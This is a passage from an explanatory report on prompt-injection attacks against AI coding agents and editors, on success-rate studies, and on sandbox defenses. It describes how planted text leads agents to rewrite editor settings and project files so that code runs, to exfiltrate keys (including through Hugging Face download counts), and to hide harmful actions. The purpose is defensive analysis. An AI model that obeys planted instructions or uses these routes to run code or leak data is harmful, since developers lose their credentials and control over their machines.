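These leaks received moderate scores, 5.9 for Cursor and 5.5 for Junie. NVD's record for Roo Code lists its vulnerability as "moderate" because the attacker must already be able to submit prompts to the agent. That condition lowers the risk less than the rating implies, since prompt injection is neither rare nor close to being solved, and anyone who can get text in front of the agent can attempt it.

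### A setting that names a program

Editors often run other programs. To check code in PHP, a language for websites, VS Code runs a copy of PHP from the developer's machine. A setting contains the location of that copy, so an agent that can change the setting can make the editor run a different program.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025) describes this flaw in Roo Code, which fixed it in version 3.22.6. The attack worked only if the developer had turned on automatic approval for writing files. The record gives the PHP setting as one example of the "multiple ways" to run code through VS Code's settings.

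Zed's agent had a similar flaw. It could run commands without the usual approval by creating or changing a project's configuration file, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025). Zed fixed this in version 0.197.3. Users who could not update were advised to stop using the agent panel or limit the agent's access to files.

In Cursor, the flaw had the same cause as CurXecute. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), the agent could also create VS Code's settings file without approval if the project had none. The missing approval step therefore allowed code to be run in two ways, through the agent's MCP settings or through the editor's settings. Version 1.3.9 fixed both flaws.

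The Hacker News also lists CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot settings flaw, under this heading. Rehberger's attack changed a setting that controlled the agent, but VS Code keeps that setting in the same file as its ordinary ones. Marzouk's chain therefore differs less from the older attacks than the new name suggests. His contribution was to show that protecting the agent's own settings would leave many others open to attack.

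### A project file that covers several folders

VS Code lets developers open several folders as one project. A separate file lists the folders and can hold settings for all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61590* notes that VS Code creates an untitled file of this kind automatically.

If an editor protects its usual settings file but not this one, an agent can put the dangerous setting here instead. An agent can also add a folder from elsewhere on the disk to the list of folders. This can expand what the editor counts as inside the workspace, and therefore where edits need no approval.

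INCIBE's record describes the flaw in Cursor as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2025-54130. Cursor fixed the bypass in version 1.7, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-61590* lists every earlier version as affected. Roo Code's version of the flaw is CVE-2025-58372.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a post in which Marzouk said he had bypassed the August fix for CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot. Microsoft disclosed the new flaw on 20 November with a fix in VS Code 1.106.2, and credited Marzouk and two other researchers.

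Microsoft first described the flaw as a way to bypass a security feature. Intruder's copy of the record still has that description, with a score of 5.7. On 25 November, Microsoft corrected the impact to remote code execution and updated the score to 8.0 (*MSRC_CVE-2025-64660*, 2025). A company that sorted its updates by score in the first five days would have ranked this one too low. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

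The advisory says the user must trust the malicious file and ask Copilot for help, so Microsoft again rated user interaction as "Required". The Hacker News describes the attack as needing no user interaction, because edits inside the workspace need no approval by default. Both accounts describe a developer who opens a project and makes an ordinary request.

### Repairs, silent repairs and warnings

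The table shows how vendors responded to each attack. A dash means The Hacker News does not list the product under that attack, but the product may still have been vulnerable. Zed, for example, also fetched remote schemas.

| Product | Remote schema | Setting that names a program | Multi-folder project file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150, fixed in 0.51.0 | CVE-2025-54130, fixed in 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-61590, fixed in 1.7 |
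| GitHub Copilot | No CVE | CVE-2025-53773, fixed in August 2025 | CVE-2025-64660, fixed in VS Code 1.106.2 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097, search tool restricted in 3.20.3 | CVE-2025-53536, fixed in 3.22.6 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| Junie | CVE-2025-58335, fixed by August 2025 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012, fixed in 0.197.3 | – |
| Kiro | No CVE | Fixed in 0.1.42, no CVE | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

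Kiro is an AI coding editor from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. On 15 July 2025, the day Kiro was released, Rehberger reported that planted text could make its agent change the editor settings or the MCP settings and then run code. Kiro version 0.1.42, released on 1 August, asks for confirmation before such changes in Supervised mode but not in Autopilot mode. In an October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS thanks Marzouk, Rehberger's blog and HiddenLayer for their work on this issue and related ones.

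AWS wrote that the attack "requires local system access", but Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes a much easier attack, in which the agent reads the instructions in source code. The AWS wording is true only in the sense that the text has to reach the developer's machine, which happens when the developer downloads a stranger's project.

AWS fixed the flaw quickly but issued no CVE number. Many companies compare their installed software against CVE records to find out what needs updating, and a flaw without a number doesn't show up in that check.

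The Hacker News reports that Anthropic addressed the Claude Code findings with a security warning. This approach has some merit, since Anthropic did not create VS Code's features and cannot switch them off for everyone. But a warning helps only the developers who read it and change how they work, and Roo Code's developers, who were in much the same position, restricted what their agent could read and change.

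### "Secure for AI" and the problem of too many features

As a general response, Marzouk proposes a principle he calls "Secure for AI". Software companies already try to make products secure by design and secure by default. He wants them also to consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time, including through features that were harmless before. He thinks the same problem exists outside editors, such as in agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs like building and testing software.

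On his personal blog, Victor Queiroz agrees with the principle but thinks the real problem is that the agent can modify the system it runs in. He argues that the design would be dangerous even if prompt injection were impossible. This claim is a little too strong for the schema attack, which requires someone to choose a hostile address. It is more convincing for settings files, which an agent could break by mistake.

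"Secure for AI" is difficult mainly because an editor has too many features to list. VS Code has many settings, and third-party extensions add more. A vendor would have to work out what an agent could do with each of them, and do so again whenever the editor or an extension changed.

The 2025 fixes suggest that this is a real obstacle. Roo Code 3.20.3 protected configuration files from automatically approved edits, according to SentinelOne, but the agent could still write to VS Code's settings files until 3.22.6. Roo Code then received another CVE for the multi-folder file, which Cursor and Microsoft also had to revisit. Even a complete list can fail, as Cursor's did because its check was case-sensitive.

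New features add to the work of securing an editor. In December 2025, the security company Mindgard reported a data leak through Kiro's Powers feature, which fetches a registry over the network. According to AVID, a public database of AI flaws, a folder name containing instructions could make Kiro send the contents of private files to an attacker's website. The timeline in Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* lists the report to Amazon on 11 December but no fix. Powers was Kiro's own feature, so a review of the underlying editor would have missed the flaw.

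Marzouk also advises developers to use agents only on projects and MCP servers they trust, and to check added sources for hidden instructions. He warns that even file names can contain an injection, as the Kiro leak confirmed. This advice is sensible for a small project, but few people could follow it for a large one with hundreds of outside libraries.

The length of the list matters less for some defences than for others. Marzouk recommends giving agents' tools as few privileges as possible, which limits the damage whichever feature the attacker uses. Roo Code's repaired search tool is an example. But the restriction has to hold for every tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026) describes a tool in Copilot 1.372.0 that was meant to fetch web pages but could also read files outside the workspace without approval. Even then, a coding agent has to be able to write files, which is most of what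 Marzouk's attacks need.

Requiring approval for edits to sensitive files depends heavily on which files are on the list. Asking about every edit would avoid that problem, but OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers already run their agents with automatic acceptance on. In Marzouk's tests, approval also came too late to stop the schema leak.

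Rehberger suggested to AWS that Kiro keep sensitive options, such as the list of allowed commands, in the user's profile instead of the workspace. If no file in the project could make the editor run a program, developers would have far fewer files to protect. But teams often share settings through the project, so each member would have to set up the editor separately. The protection would also fail if the agent could write to the profile.

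Defenders can restrict outgoing traffic without knowing which feature sends the data. If the editor can contact only approved addresses, a request for a schema on an attacker's server fails, just as a request for an image would. The limit has to cover the editor as well as the agent's commands, because the editor makes the request in the schema attack. EchoLeak got around such a limit by sending data through an approved Microsoft service. A network limit also does not stop a changed setting from starting a program, although it restricts what that program can send.

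According to Tom's Hardware, Marzouk concluded that nobody can eliminate this class of flaws in the short term because the editors were not designed for agents. He told Resilient Cyber that the most important control is isolation, for example running the tools in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the developer's own. A program started through a forgotten setting could then access only what the developer had put in the virtual machine. That would still include the source code and any keys the project needs, so isolation works best with limits on outgoing traffic.

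## From September 2025: tests of how often injected instructions succeed

Marzouk and Rehberger looked for weaknesses in a product until they found an attack that worked. Their reports prove that an attack is possible but give little idea of how often it works, because researchers describe the attempt that succeeded, and the same text can fail on the next attempt.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instructions. To measure it, testers have to choose the attacks in advance, define success and count the failures too. Liu and colleagues published the first large measurement for AI coding editors in September 2025.

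### 314 attacks hidden in rule files

Liu and colleagues built a testing framework called AIShellJack. They made its 314 payloads from a public library of commands that security teams use to check whether their monitoring software notices an attack. The library follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The payloads cover 70 of these techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account.

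Most payloads described an action in neutral language and left the model to write the command. The researchers removed words like "steal" that might have alerted the model, and added a standard introduction that presented the action as a required part of debugging. They then put each payload in a rule file from a popular public collection.

For each test, the framework opened a project containing the poisoned rule file and prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. It then logged the agent's terminal commands for up to three minutes. The five projects had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code and included a C++ program, a browser extension and two Python projects.

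The researchers ran all 314 payloads on each of the five projects in Cursor's Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model. On the TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both Cursor and Copilot. They ran 2,826 tests in total.

In Auto mode, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% depending on the project. Payloads that gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time. Developers routinely run commands that do this, so little about them would lead a model to refuse. Payloads that sent data out had the lowest success rate, 55.6%, but there were only nine of them.

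The agents also carried out some plainly dangerous actions. One payload contained instructions to change the file that controls who can log in to the machine remotely, and four of the five combinations of editor and model followed them.

### How the researchers judged success

The agents wrote their own commands, which might not match the expected command exactly, so the researchers' program compared them with it part by part and treated some tools as equivalent. An attack counted as successful if at least a fifth of the expected parts appeared, or if any matching part did more than routine setup.

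This rule is generous. To check it, two of the researchers reviewed 339 of the results by hand. The program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, but only 89.6% of those attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share applied to the highest success rate, the rate would fall from 84.1% to about 75%.

The 83.4% success rate for the TypeScript project in Auto mode is a share of all 314 payloads, although the paper's text contradicts its table on this point. In the text, Liu and colleagues write that the agent ran commands for 89% of the payloads and that 83.4% of these executions were successful attacks, which would mean that only about 74% of all payloads succeeded. But their table lists 83.4% as successful attacks, 12.1% as tests in which the agent ran no command, and 4.5% as tests with only harmless commands. These shares add up to 100% and correspond to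 262, 38 and 14 payloads. By these figures, the attack succeeded in 95% of the tests in which the agent ran any command.

### The same models in two editors

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor (Auto mode) | 83.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% |

These rates are for the TypeScript project and come from the paper's table of outcomes. The paper's text gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but 73.9% fits the other outcomes. The outcomes for Claude in Cursor add up to almost 104%, so at least one of them is wrong.

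Both models were more resistant in Copilot than in Cursor. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the results do not show which model is safer. Something in the editors must have made a difference, perhaps their instructions to the model or the way they present rule files. Liu and colleagues could not identify the cause because they could not see the conversations between editor and model.

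### What the test assumed

The researchers assumed that the developer had already imported the poisoned rule file and had let the agent run any command without asking. They therefore measured only what happens once both conditions are met. A laboratory test can't measure how often developers import such a file.

Liu and colleagues argue that attacks can also work without automatic execution. In 314 further tests, they told the agent to put the harmful command into the project's source code, and in 88.2% of them it wrote a file containing the malicious code. The argument is reasonable because developers routinely run their own projects, but this figure measures only whether the agent wrote the code. The developer would still have to run it and might read it first.

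Success depended heavily on the wording of the injection. Of 20 sampled payloads, 15 to 19 succeeded however the researchers phrased the developer's request. When they removed the language that made the action sound compulsory from the payloads, at most one succeeded. The headline rates therefore apply to well-worded injections. The researchers used no disguises beyond neutral wording, however, so a determined attacker might do better.

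Liu and colleagues chose the models in May 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several generations since. The rates describe mid-2025 products with their approval prompts turned off, and don't measure the risk of using Cursor or Copilot today.

### Independent tests of newer agents

Tests of coding agents in 2026 generally found lower but still worrying success rates. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on repositories where the attacker's text was in a configuration or test file. The agents ran in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the machine. When the user asked for help setting up a project, the attack succeeded in 31.0% of runs with Codex and GPT-5.4, and in 5.6% with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6.

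In OpenCode, another coding agent, GPT-5.4 followed the injection in only 17.1% of runs. The gap was much wider on a second task, where the same model followed the injection in 51.3% of runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode. These results support what Liu and colleagues found with Cursor and Copilot.

The results of the two studies differ on how the user's wording affects attack success. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 12.5% of runs when the setup request was terse and in 32.5% when it was vague and full of typing errors. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on about 40 runs. Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but a 20-point gap is less likely to be.

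*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 on standard cases of indirect prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex and 16.7% of the time against Claude Code. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks during the attacks, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so some of its apparent resistance may come from getting less done.

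When the malicious text was in the agent's file of standing instructions, the same kind of file Liu and colleagues had used, the success rate rose to 63.3% for Codex and was 13.3% for Claude Code. Codex gives standing instructions a high-priority role, which may explain why this location worked so much better.

These attacks used prepared text, whereas *IterInject* (2026) tested an attacker who rewrites the text after seeing how the agent responds. Against Claude Code with its usual layers of protection, a plain instruction and a disguised one written without feedback each achieved one of nine goals. Repeated rewriting achieved five, including all three that involved leaking information, but fully achieved none of the three that required lasting changes to files. Nine goals are too few for a reliable percentage, but the increase shows how much a test with fixed attacks can miss.

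*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The tasks involved coding, using other tools and controlling a computer. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, which real attackers usually can't. To win, they had to make the agent both act harmfully and conceal it. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded.

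Those rates are averages over good and bad attempts by people of varying skill, so an expert's success rate could be higher than 0.5%. Attacks also had to be concealed to count as successes, which made success harder than in Liu and colleagues' test, where running the command was enough.

Real attackers may be less skilled than the competitors. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 injections that people had placed on GitHub and tried each once on five models with simulated tools. The attacks failed on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. On the fifth, a small, fast model, about one in five worked, mostly when the model was assigned to sort incoming issues.

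Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. This stops the attack, but it could also let anyone who can post an issue stop the agent from working. Removing hidden comments before the model read the text prevented every attack that had otherwise succeeded, but it would also remove hidden instructions that projects use legitimately.

### The rates that developers publish

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Some of the prompt-injection tests in these cards are the companies' own, and others come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests.

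OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test using GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. OpenAI also trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test shows that the training worked against that kind of attack. A human attacker may try something quite different.

Gray Swan tested Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, using 1,810 attacks collected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. It estimated that the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

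In July, Anthropic published results from a Gray Swan benchmark in its card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two cards give different rates for Sol, 20.0% and 27.0%. The sets of attacks or the model's settings may have differed, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't safely be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra improved on Sol by the same proportion in Anthropic's figures, its rate would be about 6%. This rough guess suggests that Opus 5 would still have a lower rate.

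In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards.

Gray Swan's overall rate combines coding with other tasks, and risk can vary widely between tasks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards failed in all 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

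A result of zero does not prove that the model is immune. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that 200 in a row would fail. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June card gives later coding figures of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 against an adaptive attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so either resistance had got worse or Anthropic had made the test harder. The second seems more likely, since Anthropic had good reason to improve a test that its model had passed perfectly.

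Readers of these cards also need to check which kind of injection a figure describes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach coding agents.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

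PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. A short calculation shows why. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

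With *p* at 1%, the formula gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Developers' results for several Claude models can be compared with the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
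|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time because the single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios, some of which are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the rest, the average rate is 1%, but trying 100 times in the same scenario does not make success more likely. A formula based on the average rate therefore tends to overstate the danger of repeated attempts on one target.

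If an attacker learns from failures, the starting rate can instead understate the success of later attempts, as the increase from one goal to five in *IterInject* shows. An attacker can also buy the same coding agent the victim uses, rewrite the text until it works there, and plant only the finished version. The victim's logs might then contain only a single, successful attempt.

If one injected text reaches 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of following it, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence affects how much the total varies. If the developers all use the same model, the text may fail almost everywhere or work on far more than 100 machines.

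### Where the tests agree, and whether newer models resist better

The rates in this table are not on one scale, because the tests gave attackers different advantages.

| Test | Run by | Attacker | Attempts | System attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Academic researchers | Fixed text in rule files | 1 | Editors with approval prompts off | 41.1% to 84.1% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Independent researchers | Fixed text in project files | 1 | Coding agents in containers | 5.6% to 31.0% in the standard setup task |
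| *AutoRedClaw* | Independent researchers | Standard test cases | 1 per case | Codex and Claude Code | 23.3% and 16.7% |
| *IterInject* | Independent researchers | Rewrites text after feedback | Several | Claude Code with its protections | 5 of 9 goals |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Organisers of a public contest | Sees the full conversation | Average per attempt | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% |
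| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | Independent researchers | Text from real attacks | 1 | Five models with simulated tools | About 20% on one model, failure on four |
| Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Gray Swan with OpenAI | Collected attacks | 15 | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Gray Swan's benchmark | Benchmark attacks | 1 and 15 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% and 2.0% |

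The tests consistently show that the program around the model affects how often injections succeed, and that better attackers succeed more often. But estimates of the remaining risk differ. Independent researchers still found success rates of around 20% in 2026, while the lowest rates in system cards are below 1% for a single attempt. This is partly because the independent tests of complete coding agents mostly used older models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet models from before Claude 5) rather than Opus 5 or Astra.

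The choice of attacks may explain more. In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models transferred to many others, with success rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks that worked on vulnerable models rarely transferred to stronger ones. A fixed set of attacks developed on older, weaker models can therefore make a new model look safer than it would if people attacked it directly.

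The newest flagship models resist better on the same tests. Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from 27.0% to 8.5% between Sol and Astra. These are large improvements, and they count even though the companies published them.

But newer models are not always safer. Sol scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's comparison. In *Beyond the Payload*, moving Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered the attack success rate from 31.0% to 25.0% for the standard setup request but raised it from 10.0% to 17.5% in one test-file task. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. The competition's organisers concluded that a model's family and training affected resistance more than its general ability did.

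Smaller models need separate attention because companies often choose them for cheap, automatic jobs such as sorting issues, where strangers write most of the input. The small model that followed the injected instructions in about a fifth of the real GitHub attacks was doing this kind of work. A low attack success rate against an AI company's flagship model is weak evidence of how well an agent running on a smaller model would resist the same attacks.

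The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In coding tests, all attacks on Opus 4.6 also failed, but some later succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so developers still need a sandbox or a check on the agent's actions for the attacks that get through.

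## October 2025 to mid-2026: sandboxes and automatic approval replace constant prompts

For most of 2025, the developer was the main check on a coding agent's actions. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this was workable because most users were programmers, who can read a command and judge what it would do. From October 2025, vendors began to rely less on that judgment. They limited what a command could reach, then let a second model answer many of the remaining approval prompts.

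### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when someone has to approve one request after another. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of what a coding agent tries to do is harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most requests too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, and fatigue can't explain that rate. Usage data can't show how many of the approved requests a developer would have refused after reading them properly.

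Still, someone who refuses only one request in 14 will come to expect the next one to be fine. Haugland (2026) adds in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, an article from Cursor, that the problem gets worse when engineers have to switch between prompts from several agents running at once.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This can catch an agent that slowly drifts from the task, but it is much less useful against a planted instruction, which may need only one command to send a key to an attacker.

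Cursor's allowlist, introduced in version 1.3, spared developers some approval prompts, but many entries turned out to be too broad. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a launch note for version 2.0, gives the example of "find", a seemingly harmless file-search command that can also run another program on each file it finds. Cursor decided to let most commands run and restrict what they could access, rather than write much finer rules for each command.

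### What the operating system enforces

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code on 20 October 2025, and Cursor 2.0 added one on macOS the same autumn. Both sandboxes use existing operating system restrictions.

When the agent runs a command in a sandbox, the editor starts it with a list of restrictions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks every attempt to open a file or a network connection, without involving the model. The restrictions also apply to any program that the command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

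A sandboxed command can usually write only to the workspace, and in Cursor and Codex also to temporary folders. Some workspace files need extra protection because the editor acts on their contents. Cursor's macOS sandbox rules block writes to VS Code's settings folder, multi-folder project files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Marzouk's attacks had relied on such settings and project files. But the sandbox rules that Haugland published leave Cursor's folders for rules, commands and skills writable, so planted text could in principle cause a command to add a rule that the agent follows in later sessions.

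Limits on reading are much looser. Claude Code and Cursor both let a sandboxed command read almost the whole disk by default, presumably because programming tools keep their files in many places. Users can exclude folders, and Cursor hides any file they put on an ignore list. Without these exclusions, a command may be able to read private keys stored outside the project.

The network limit then has to stop those keys from leaving. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested domain against a list of permitted ones and asks the developer about any new domain. The file limits protect the network limit, because a command that could change files anywhere on the disk could tamper with a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

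Anthropic overstated the protection when it wrote in its announcement that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Sandboxing*, the sandbox covers only terminal commands and the programs they start. MCP tools and Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the approval rules instead. A hijacked agent can also put harmful code in the workspace, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox.

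An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why a limit outside the model is still useful. A researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like ordinary work but included a step to send cloud-server keys to an outside address, and the colleague ran it. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. This was direct injection, since the user supplied the text, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's request had none to detect. A block on unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer.

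Sandboxes reduced interruptions. Anthropic counted 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things, and neither figure measures how many attacks the sandboxes prevented. By February 2026, a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

The remaining prompts mostly appear when a command needs something outside the sandbox. Cursor found that its agent kept retrying blocked commands, so it changed the error messages to name the restriction and sometimes recommend asking for more access. This makes the agent more useful, but a hijacked agent can also ask for more access. The sandbox itself can have flaws, as the DuneSlide reports on Cursor later showed.

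A virtual machine or a remote server gives stronger separation. Cursor rejected virtual machines for local use because they start slowly and use too much memory. Cloud versions of these agents spare the developer these problems and can keep secrets away from the agent altogether. Claude Code on the web keeps a developer's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them to a request only after checking details such as which branch of the project the agent is changing. Codex cloud makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts.

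### How the defaults compare

Few developers change security settings, so the defaults matter a great deal. The table lists the defaults as of the date of each vendor's documentation, and any of them may have changed since.

| Product | Documentation as of | Sandbox for commands | Network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 10 May 2026 | On | Blocked, or limited to a built-in list of sites |
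| Claude Code | 26 May 2026 | Off until the user turns it on | Asks about each new site |
| Codex | 7 June 2026 | On | Off |
| VS Code with Copilot | 18 November 2026 | Optional, in preview | Allowed |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the strictest combination. Codex can edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. Codex also makes Git's folder and its own settings folder read-only. It searches the web through an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new text to the agent. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

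Cursor's *Terminal* documentation gives two different defaults for network access. One table lists access as blocked, while another lists it as allowed for sites on Cursor's built-in list. If the sandbox can't run on a Linux machine, Cursor asks before each command, whereas Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to treat this as an error.

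GitHub added local sandboxes to Copilot much later. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 2 June, with central controls that let companies require a sandbox for their staff. In November, VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still listed manual approval as the default, although common read-only commands run without a prompt. VS Code advises users to turn on the sandbox and check its network settings, because the sandbox allows outgoing connections by default. A Copilot user who turns it on without changing those settings therefore gets limits on writing but very little protection against data leaks.

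Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini CLI described a sandbox that was off unless the user turned it on or chose "yolo" mode, which approves every action. Mittelstandcafe (2026) reports that yolo mode did not enforce users' fine-grained lists of permitted tools, so a tool could run even if the list excluded it. Google published an advisory on 24 April 2026 and fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1.

In 2025, Zed's agent could run code through a project's settings. Zed now turns on its sandbox by default. The agent can request more access, but not permission to write to Git's folder, because scripts there run outside the sandbox.

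### Permitted commands and permitted sites

A sandbox with no exceptions would make ordinary work impossible, because projects need to download libraries and some programs don't run in a sandbox at all. Every product therefore has lists of exceptions.

In Cursor, a command on the allowlist runs outside the sandbox and without a prompt. When a sandboxed command fails, the developer can add it to the list with one click, and it stays exempt from then on. A command's name does not guarantee what it will run. In the flaw that danusminimus found, changed settings made a familiar command run an attacker's code.

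VS Code compares the parts of a command with the developer's rules. Its documentation calls this "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the editor can misread the syntax of some shells and miss disguised commands. A rule against a command only makes the editor ask for approval instead of blocking it. OpenAI recommends approving a narrow command, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of a whole programming language. Approving a language allows any code written in it to run.

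Lists of allowed sites have a similar weakness. Cursor's built-in list has nearly 100 entries, including GitHub, GitLab and the main sources of software libraries. But anyone can open an account on GitHub, and Anthropic warns its users that allowing the whole site can give attackers a way to send out stolen data. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name a program gives and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a site that is not on the list.

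CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code, shows how data can leak through a permitted site even if the agent never posts anything there. Claude Code retrieves web pages with a tool called WebFetch. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool's list of approved hosts included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. WebFetch could therefore fetch any page there without asking for permission, including files in an attacker's collection.

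PT Security's *PT-2026-50594* reproduces the advisory, which describes how this allowed private data to leak. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker who had planted instructions in the agent's context could make it request particular files in the attacker's collection, encoding the private data in the pattern of downloads. Each request looked like ordinary reading. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists files and environment variables, which often hold keys, among the data at risk.

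Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.163 and delivered the fix through automatic updates. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), published on 23 June, classifies the weakness as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs" and lists a CVSS version 4.0 score of 6.0, with user interaction rated as "Passive". The command sandbox would not have helped, because WebFetch is a separate tool.

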